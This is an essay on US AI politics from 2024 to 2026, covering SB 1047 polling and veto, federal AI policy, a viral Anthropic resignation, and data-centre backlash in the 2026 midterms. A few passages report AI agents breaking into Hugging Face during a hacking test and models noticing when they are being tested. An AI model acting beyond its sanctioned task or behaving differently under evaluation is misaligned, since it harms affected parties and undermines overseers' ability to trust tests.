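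Both sides commissioned polls. *New Poll*, released on 9 July by Colson's AI Policy Institute (AIPI), found that 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Respondents had read arguments from both sides, including that the bill would push companies out of the state and hit small developers hardest. Among Republicans, 44% supported it and 33% opposed it. AIPI also reported 64% support among technology workers, though a sample of 1,000 Californians can't have included many of them.

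The California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll in which more likely voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it. The questionnaire, *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), explains why. Before asking for people's views, the pollsters told them that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that it might drive jobs out of California. They gave no argument in favour. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small startups build.

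| Poll | Who answered | How the pollster presented the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, with arguments for and against | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI, later in the summer | California voters | The bill as then written | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* | Likely California voters | Fines for startups, with arguments against only | More oppose than support |
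| AIPI, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Wording agreed with an economist who opposed the bill | 2.5 times as many support as oppose |

The September poll is the most trustworthy of the four because each side could stop the other from loading the question. It suggests that a clear plurality of Californians, and perhaps a majority, liked the idea once it was explained to them. A national poll from Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, found higher support, at 80% of registered voters (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). The polls are very weak evidence of how much voters cared about the bill. Results varied widely with the wording, as one would expect if most respondents were hearing of the bill for the first time.

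Legislators also supported the bill. An early version passed the state senate 32 to 1, and the first count on the Assembly floor was 41 to 9 in favor. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the most expensive models. He thought this would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky.

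The argument about small models in Newsom's veto message has some merit. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, then by January 2027, when the bill's definition of a covered model was due to expire, a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold in autumn 2024 with about a tenth of the computing, and the bill would not have covered the new model. But by then people would have had more than two years to learn what such a model could do, and Wiener was concerned about abilities nobody had seen before, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. The argument also supports a broader bill. Zvi answered the message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, and noted that for the most part the bill required developers only to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

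Newsom also complained that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous month, all of which he said addressed specific, known risks. Insiders could point to trends in computing power and exam scores, but nobody could show him where on those trends a model would become able to kill people. Aschenbrenner had much the same difficulty when he tried to say when a model could do AI research.

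### After the September hearing

Twelve days before the veto, Toner, Saunders and two other former insiders testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing. Hawley, the senior Republican, valued their testimony because none of them still worked for a leading AI company. He said they did not have "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture" that chief executives had.

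Blumenthal went further than his witnesses, declaring AGI "very far from science fiction" and drawing the lesson from social media that Congress should not trust the big technology companies. An opinion piece in TIME the following month argued that Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing or metaphor until then, and that the hearing "might have broken through". The piece made modest proposals that the government should know what the companies were building and that the companies should protect their models from theft. Saunders had testified that for long stretches hundreds of OpenAI employees could have got past the company's controls and stolen its best systems.

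Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were already sympathetic. They had proposed a licensing scheme for advanced AI a year before the hearing, so the testimony gave them better arguments for something they already wanted. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing any law that addressed the testimony. The two senators introduced a bill to require evaluations of the most advanced models in September 2025, but it's hard to credit the four witnesses with much of that a full year after they testified.

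### What the White House believed

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which his executive order on AI had called for a year earlier. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the think tank CSIS.

The opening statement of policy refers to "increasingly general-purpose" systems and does not use the term AGI, but its reasoning is very close to Aschenbrenner's. Biden's officials wrote that nobody can predict technology with certainty but that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". They listed better algorithms, more efficient chips, companies' growing willingness to spend, and more data. Aschenbrenner measured the first three in orders of magnitude. The officials stopped short of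 his conclusion and gave no year for AGI.

The officials concluded that the United States could lose its lead to competitors, mainly China, and that the new systems might be dangerous. To protect the lead, the memorandum orders agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, look for ways to shorten the permitting of data centres and power lines, and defend the laboratories against foreign spies. To deal with the danger, it gives the National Security Agency 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and gives the Department of Energy the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

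The orders bound federal agencies, but the tests were voluntary for companies. The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, had 180 days to examine at least two leading models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It had to check whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, so the idea that AI might speed up AI research was now part of official testing. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated, and the institute published results on a model from each before the end of the year.

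Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. This fairly describes the memorandum's emphasis but leaves out its pages on testing.

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, explained his thinking after leaving office, in a March 2025 episode of Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and had been trying to get journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. He defined AGI as a system that could do almost any cognitive task a person can. He thought keeping the United States' lead was fundamental to national security because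 reaching AGI would bring economic, military and intelligence advantages.

Buchanan was less certain than the episode's title suggested. When Klein spoke of the most transformative technology in history arriving within two or three years, Buchanan recommended "intellectual humility". He said one could conclude from the lines on the graph that AGI was coming soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027. Marcus took this as a hint that Buchanan doubted the date. Klein told Marcus by email that Buchanan was probably talking about what to do rather than when AGI would arrive, and the mention of a plan makes Klein's reading more natural.

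Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, thinks outsiders should make very little of the fact that a president's adviser believed AGI was imminent. He thinks the industry has a financial interest in the belief and has fooled many people in government who aren't technical experts. Buchanan, the adviser, had access to intelligence that outsiders could not see, but he also spent his days with people from the laboratories. He knew their social scene too, since he worried on the podcast about loose security at San Francisco house parties. If his confidence came from those conversations and public trend lines, it adds nothing to what the insiders had already said, though it would count for much more if it came from classified evidence or the government's own tests. He described the argument as drawing lines on a graph, which suggests he was relying on the conversations and trend lines.

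Marcus also denies that AGI was a neglected idea by then. He points to Buchanan, to Musk, and to the British and American safety institutes, which he thinks the two governments set up largely on the premise that AGI was near. The *TIME* piece had described Washington as dismissive of the idea. The two accounts may describe different parts of the government. A handful of White House staff can share a belief that most members of Congress have never thought about, and one of those staff can write it into a memorandum.

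### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports to Congress every year on how trade with China affects national security. On 19 November all 12 of its members, from both parties, approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

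They wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first. The Pentagon reserves this rating for its most urgent programmes. The recommendation contains no plan for controlling AGI once the United States has it.

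The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes AGI as most people use the term, while the second describes something close to superintelligence. A program could meet the first standard and still be many years from the second, so Congress would not have known when the project was finished.

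In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to lead the world by 2030, but the industry it foresaw was worth about as much as ordinary market forecasts now expect. Lovely also found that the report referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four while the United States had dozens.

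Seth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Lovely was nitpicking. He argued that the commissioners could get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and that a Chinese document from 2017 was weak evidence of what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024. He agreed that China was probably not racing yet, but feared that an American project would make it start. Lovely answered that a commission with this budget and subject would surely have printed good evidence if it had any. Lovely seems right about the evidence, but Seth's worry about provoking China doesn't depend on that question.

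The proposal closely resembles Aschenbrenner's, which had appeared five months earlier, including the reference to the Manhattan Project. No document shows that the commissioners took it from him, and they were already predisposed to like it. Their statutory job is to look for threats from China, so almost any important technology will look like a race to them. Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. AGI gave people who already wanted to compete with China another reason to do so.

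The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme.

### The presidential campaign

In July 2024, Republicans adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order was mostly addressed to federal agencies, but it contained the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier models. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Wiener also used, had to tell the government and share their safety test results.

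The Republican platform opposed AI regulation and progressive politics. It took no position on whether AGI was near, and Trump's supporters held several different views. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July, citing Biden's technology policy as a reason. J. D. Vance, Trump's running mate, suspected that big companies talked up the dangers of AI to get rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Musk also endorsed Trump in July, and in August he backed SB 1047. Ivanka Trump had recommended "Situational Awareness" to her followers. A commenter quoted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought her recommendation might matter more than the commission's report, given how much her father valued personal loyalty.

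Kamala Harris had more of a record on AI. In a November 2023 speech in London, she argued that "existential" should also cover a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Dana in Ohio had a similar worry. In her September debate with Trump, though, Harris described AI as a race that the United States had to win. Neither candidate made the safety of advanced AI an important part of the campaign, and neither had much reason to, because AI was so low on voters' list of problems.

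Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The election therefore changed AI policy, even though hardly anyone voted on that issue.

### Why the binding rules failed

The AI Now Institute sees the same policy in both presidencies. It calls the federal government the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI, ready to use investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead. That description fits the commission's recommendation and about half of Biden's memorandum well, but it fits his reporting rule badly.

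Another way to sort the year's proposals is by who had to say yes.

| Proposal | Who had to agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for AI research | Congress | Congress never reached the figure |
| Federal rules on testing before release | Congress | No law |
| SB 1047 | California's legislature and governor | Passed, then vetoed |
| Voluntary federal testing of models | The president, with willing companies | Done |
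| A Manhattan Project for AGI | Congress | No programme |
| Repeal of Biden's order | The president | Done |

Belief in powerful AI reached the executive branch, usually alongside concern about competition with China. But proposals to race China had no more success in Congress than proposals to regulate AI, and the only federal measures that took effect were ones a president could sign without Congress. Safety rules therefore failed in 2024 partly because of what people thought about AGI and partly because Congress passes few major laws of any kind.

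That still leaves SB 1047, which cleared a legislature and died on one man's desk.

One possible reason for Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is that its support was narrow. The public liked the bill when pollsters described it but had not asked for it, so he could expect to lose few votes by refusing. In the same month he signed bills on deepfakes and misinformation, which worried people much more than extinction did. This fits the explanation, but those bills also burdened the large AI companies much less, so the comparison can't separate public pressure from industry pressure. Separating them would require a rule that voters cared about strongly and the companies fought just as hard, and there was none in 2024.

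Industry opposition would explain why the bill passed both chambers and then failed at the governor's desk, where lobbyists had only one person to persuade. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If the companies' objections decided the matter, he should have been willing to sign a milder bill that some of them accepted, and in September 2025 he did. Wiener's new version dropped much of the liability but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size was evidently not enough to make him veto a bill. The comparison is imperfect because public worry about AI had grown by then and Congress had gone another year without acting.

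Disagreement among experts probably mattered less than the official documents imply. The senators gave it as their reason for leaving AGI to the committees, and Newsom asked for more science. Yet the China commission had the same divided experts to consult, and its 12 members voted unanimously for a crash programme. Doubt seems to have held officials back mainly when acting would upset somebody powerful. Officials did move faster on questions where researchers mostly agreed, such as the need for better testing, but only as far as tests the companies were willing to take.

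The election is the weakest explanation for Newsom's veto, since he wasn't on the ballot. It better explains why Congress didn't act, because senators had little time for a difficult bill in the summer of 2024. But Congress didn't act in 2025 either, which suggests that lack of time wasn't the main obstacle.

More direct evidence may exist in Newsom's calendar and correspondence for September 2024, which would show who reached him and what they asked for, and in drafts of Biden's memorandum, which would show whether anyone proposed compulsory tests and who took them out. An early draft with compulsory tests would suggest that the companies or the lawyers had them removed. If nobody in the White House had suggested such tests, officials who expected transformative AI within the decade had decided on their own that voluntary ones were enough.

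## What has carried warnings about AI to a mass public since 2024

In 2024, AI insiders gave their warnings in the Senate, in newspapers and in a 165-page document, but most voters were more concerned with other issues. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew 142 million views in about a day and a half. Eight weeks later, in the midterm elections, voters in 40 of 41 local contests sided against data centres.

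There are four likely explanations. AI may have begun to harm people in ways they could feel, such as through a lost job, a higher electricity bill or a child's attachment to a chatbot. AI systems may have caused incidents that were hard to ignore. The public may have trusted the people giving these warnings more than those who gave earlier ones. Or AI may have become capable enough to make the danger easier to see. The dates help to separate these explanations, because by several measures public opinion had soured well before the resignation.

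### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the clause in the Senate and rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the clause when she withdrew her support. Without her the clause was likely to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. If she had kept to the deal, the vote might have been close.

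The coalition against the moratorium was still unusually broad. It included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians, and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also lobbied against it, but they were a small part of the coalition. Blackburn said the clause could let technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She was also defending a law that her state, Tennessee, had passed in 2024 against AI copies of singers' voices.

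Most of these people didn't need to believe in AGI to vote or lobby as they did. Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to the insiders' argument when she objected that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. She had already voted for the House bill without noticing the clause. The senators also had an easier job than California's legislators did with SB 1047, since the senators only had to leave existing state laws alone.

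The moratorium vote is therefore good evidence for the influence of harms people already felt, but weak evidence that warnings about superintelligence had reached anyone new. A hearing that September fits this account. Almost exactly a year after Toner and Saunders testified, Hawley called parents who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides or self-harm. The parents described what had already happened to their children, rather than what might happen within a few years, as the insiders had.

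### Opinion before the September warnings

By the spring of 2026, Gallup's and YouGov's long-running polls showed people more pessimistic about AI than in 2024, while Pew's had barely changed.

Data centres explain some of this, but most of the recovery in extinction fear happened before they became a Democratic campaign issue. YouGov's measure of that fear had already reached 43% in June 2025. Democrats took up data centres only about a year before the election, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, so roughly in the autumn of 2025.

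The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The poll, which Jain reported, is the best single measurement of the gap between concern about AI and the priority voters give it, because the same people answered questions about both. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

Only about 2% of voters therefore belonged to both the 27% who thought extinction likely and the 6% who made AI a priority. About 4% made AI a priority without thinking extinction likely, so roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI seem to have had other reasons for doing so, although rounding could shift that share a good deal.

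The magazine also asked voters which industries should ban automation. They opposed a ban in most, but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, which were already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI voters' top issue.

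The nearest thing to a crisis came weeks later, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The incident gave outsiders a concrete example of AI systems doing something their developers had not intended, but it harmed a company most people had never heard of and caused no power outages.

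The same month, staff of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a collective warning like the June 2024 letter. Two months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described the backlash up to then as centred on "tangible costs", meaning lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Neither the letter nor the Hugging Face attack had changed the focus of most complaints.

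Survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% of the 1,000 adults they polled in August opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry in general.

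### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

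Hardly any of this was new, since Hinton, Leike and Sutskever had all sounded alarms before him, but the audience was much larger. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the 169 million views could come from far fewer people, many of them outside the United States. The ratio is more useful than the total because the same inflation probably affected both threads.

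The messengers' seniority doesn't explain the ratio. Leike had helped run OpenAI's main safety team, while Coxon, whom Axios called a "low-level" employee, had been at Anthropic for four months. Coxon did have an advantage in credibility, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held shares in OpenAI.

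The response of Coxon's colleagues was probably more important. Within an hour and a half Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that people inside AI companies tend to worry more the more senior they are. Then Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. In 2024 a sceptic could dismiss Leike as someone who had lost an argument at work, but Coxon was harder to dismiss because people still at the company, including its chief executive, said he was broadly right.

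Members of Congress reacted to the thread within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the industry a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu revived his bill for an AI kill switch, and Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing. Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried to suspend state AI laws the previous summer, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to back the same bill, which years of hearings had not done. The singer Sheryl Crow also posted about the thread on Instagram, which brought it to people who don't read about AI policy.

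David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had a different explanation. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, sets out his case with a timeline. The *Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so Coxon or someone else had already briefed the paper. The first three people to share the thread with comments did so within 15 minutes, and all worked for groups that campaign on AI risk. Some of those groups had received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Sacks also argued that Coxon had disclosed nothing. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet."

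Sacks is right that Coxon offered a forecast. Coxon brought no documents and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. The advance briefing also happened, though newspapers often arrange such exclusives. But an advocacy network can't explain why this warning reached so many more people than earlier ones, because much of the same network already existed in 2024 and shared the earlier warnings too. Three campaigners can help a thread start spreading, but that doesn't account for a hundred million views, the support of a senator who had been fighting regulation, or the agreement of Anthropic's chief executive.

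Timing is a better explanation. Leike resigned in May 2024, when two of the three long-running polls showed the public unusually calm about AI and there had been few serious public incidents. When Coxon posted, his audience already disliked data centres and the Hugging Face attack had unsettled Washington. He also thought models were getting harder to monitor, and said that in his work they now routinely noticed when someone was testing them. Rising capability therefore mattered mostly indirectly, by alarming insiders and making incidents like the July attack possible.

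### Polls after the resignation

News organisations ran several polls in the following weeks, and the headlines were dramatic. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported the network's own poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a threat to human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reported the results of an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked about specific risks.

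Answers to the same question from before and after the resignation would help show whether it changed anyone's mind, but no two of the extinction questions asked in 2026 match closely.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45 |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |
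| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concerned about a threat to human survival | 73 |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | October | High risk of human extinction | 33 |

The jump from 45% to 73% may partly reflect different wording, since people can worry about "a threat" to survival without worrying that AI will end the human race. The most comparable figures are The Argument's 27% and the October poll's 33%. The Argument's poll asked voters whether extinction was likely, while the October poll asked all adults whether the risk was high, so the six-point difference may or may not reflect a real rise.

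Polls on the pace of AI had similar results. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Five national polls earlier in the year had found much the same. Coxon and the company leaders who agreed with him may have made some people more certain, but a clear majority already shared their view.

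People also ranked the dangers much as they had in 2024. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, and 62% feared that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Extinction came last of the risks reported, at 33%. Hacking may have come first because of the summer's incidents, though nobody seems to have asked the same question before those incidents. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity on its own.

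Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Dana in Ohio was also worried about AI and saw no way to act on it, but Theusch, unlike Dana, took seriously the idea that machines would soon do his job.

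### The midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed this partly to anger over data centres. The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence. Voters passed 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little partisan difference among the places that passed restrictions.

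The exit polls appear to contradict one another about how much any of this influenced votes for candidates.

| Pollster | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Rate how much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| CBS News | Rate data centres as a factor | A major factor for over half |
| CNN | Pick their top issue | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4%, crime 3% |
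| Cygnal, a Republican firm | Say what drove their vote | AI last, at 1% |

NBC and CBS named data centres and asked how much they mattered, which encourages people to say they matter. The six answers to CNN's question, as reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option. Only Cygnal seems to have listed AI alongside other issues, and AI came last with 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar without the full list of options. It fits the results of Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem, to which very few people had answered AI.

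Buchanan's respondents still wanted action. When his firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and said nobody worked there. When he told them that data centres kept Netflix and satellite navigation running, they replied that both already seemed to work fine.

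Opposition to data centres may have helped some Democrats. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and beat Republican incumbents. Greg Abbott, the governor Hinojosa defeated, had called Texas the future centre of AI development before promising to stop issuing permits. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and a connection remained after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump's approval rating was 38%, and 44% of voters said they were worse off than two years earlier, so Democrats would probably have done well without the issue. Some people may also have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked had.

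The ballot measures don't have this problem, since voters were deciding directly about data centres. They also gave people like Theusch something they could do, because residents of a small town can vote on whether a data centre is built near them but not on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Two sides funded from the industry

Much of the money in these races came from people who build or invest in AI, and it went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its funders included Andreessen and Brockman, and it favored light federal rules. Public First, a rival network that shares its name with a polling firm, favored stricter rules and received money from Anthropic.

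NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports both networks' results. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats and had never said much about AI.

The industry's clearest win came in June, when Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million on his side, so money alone can't have decided that race. Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after protests from OpenAI staff. By late October the two largest AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races,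 according to an Intercept analysis relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

When the industry did spend money on close races, the results were bad for it. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that committees linked to the industry spent about that much on Darline Graham, the Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported the kind of state AI regulation the group's funders opposed.

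Scott Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help, two years after Newsom vetoed his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending. Leading the Future's spokesman replied that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### Attention, concern and belief

The gap in attention narrowed a great deal. In May 2024 a senior safety researcher's warning drew about 6 million views, and in September 2026 a junior researcher's drew 28 times as many. In his victory speech on election night, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said that tech titans build bunkers while warning that their AI risks human extinction. He may not have been thinking of Sutskever's bunker, but that kind of remark had once stayed inside OpenAI.

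There is much less evidence that the gap in belief closed. None of the autumn polls above included a question about when people expected AGI, or how AI would compare with scientists and programmers in a few years. The October poll hints that the gap remained. Only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, almost the same share that saw a high risk of extinction. Many Americans had come to share the insiders' fear without the daily use of the best models that had led insiders to it.

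In September, Axios described the same mixture by contrasting a mid-career manager, who finds AI a slightly better search engine, with an Anthropic employee who watches unreleased models improve and spends the weekend discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Coxon's thread may have frightened the manager, but on Monday the manager would still be using a chatbot to write emails, which would not suggest that superintelligence was a year or two away.

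The high job fears don't show whether the public has come to share San Francisco's view of AI's future abilities either. In October 2026, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but in 2024 Pew had already found 64% expecting fewer jobs because of AI. People can expect AI to take a lot of jobs because they think employers are greedy, without thinking the machines will be as capable as the workers. A pollster could test this by repeating the question YouGov asked in April 2026, about how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. If most people now expected a large gain over the next decade, the public would have moved towards San Francisco's view of AI's future abilities as well as its fear of AI.
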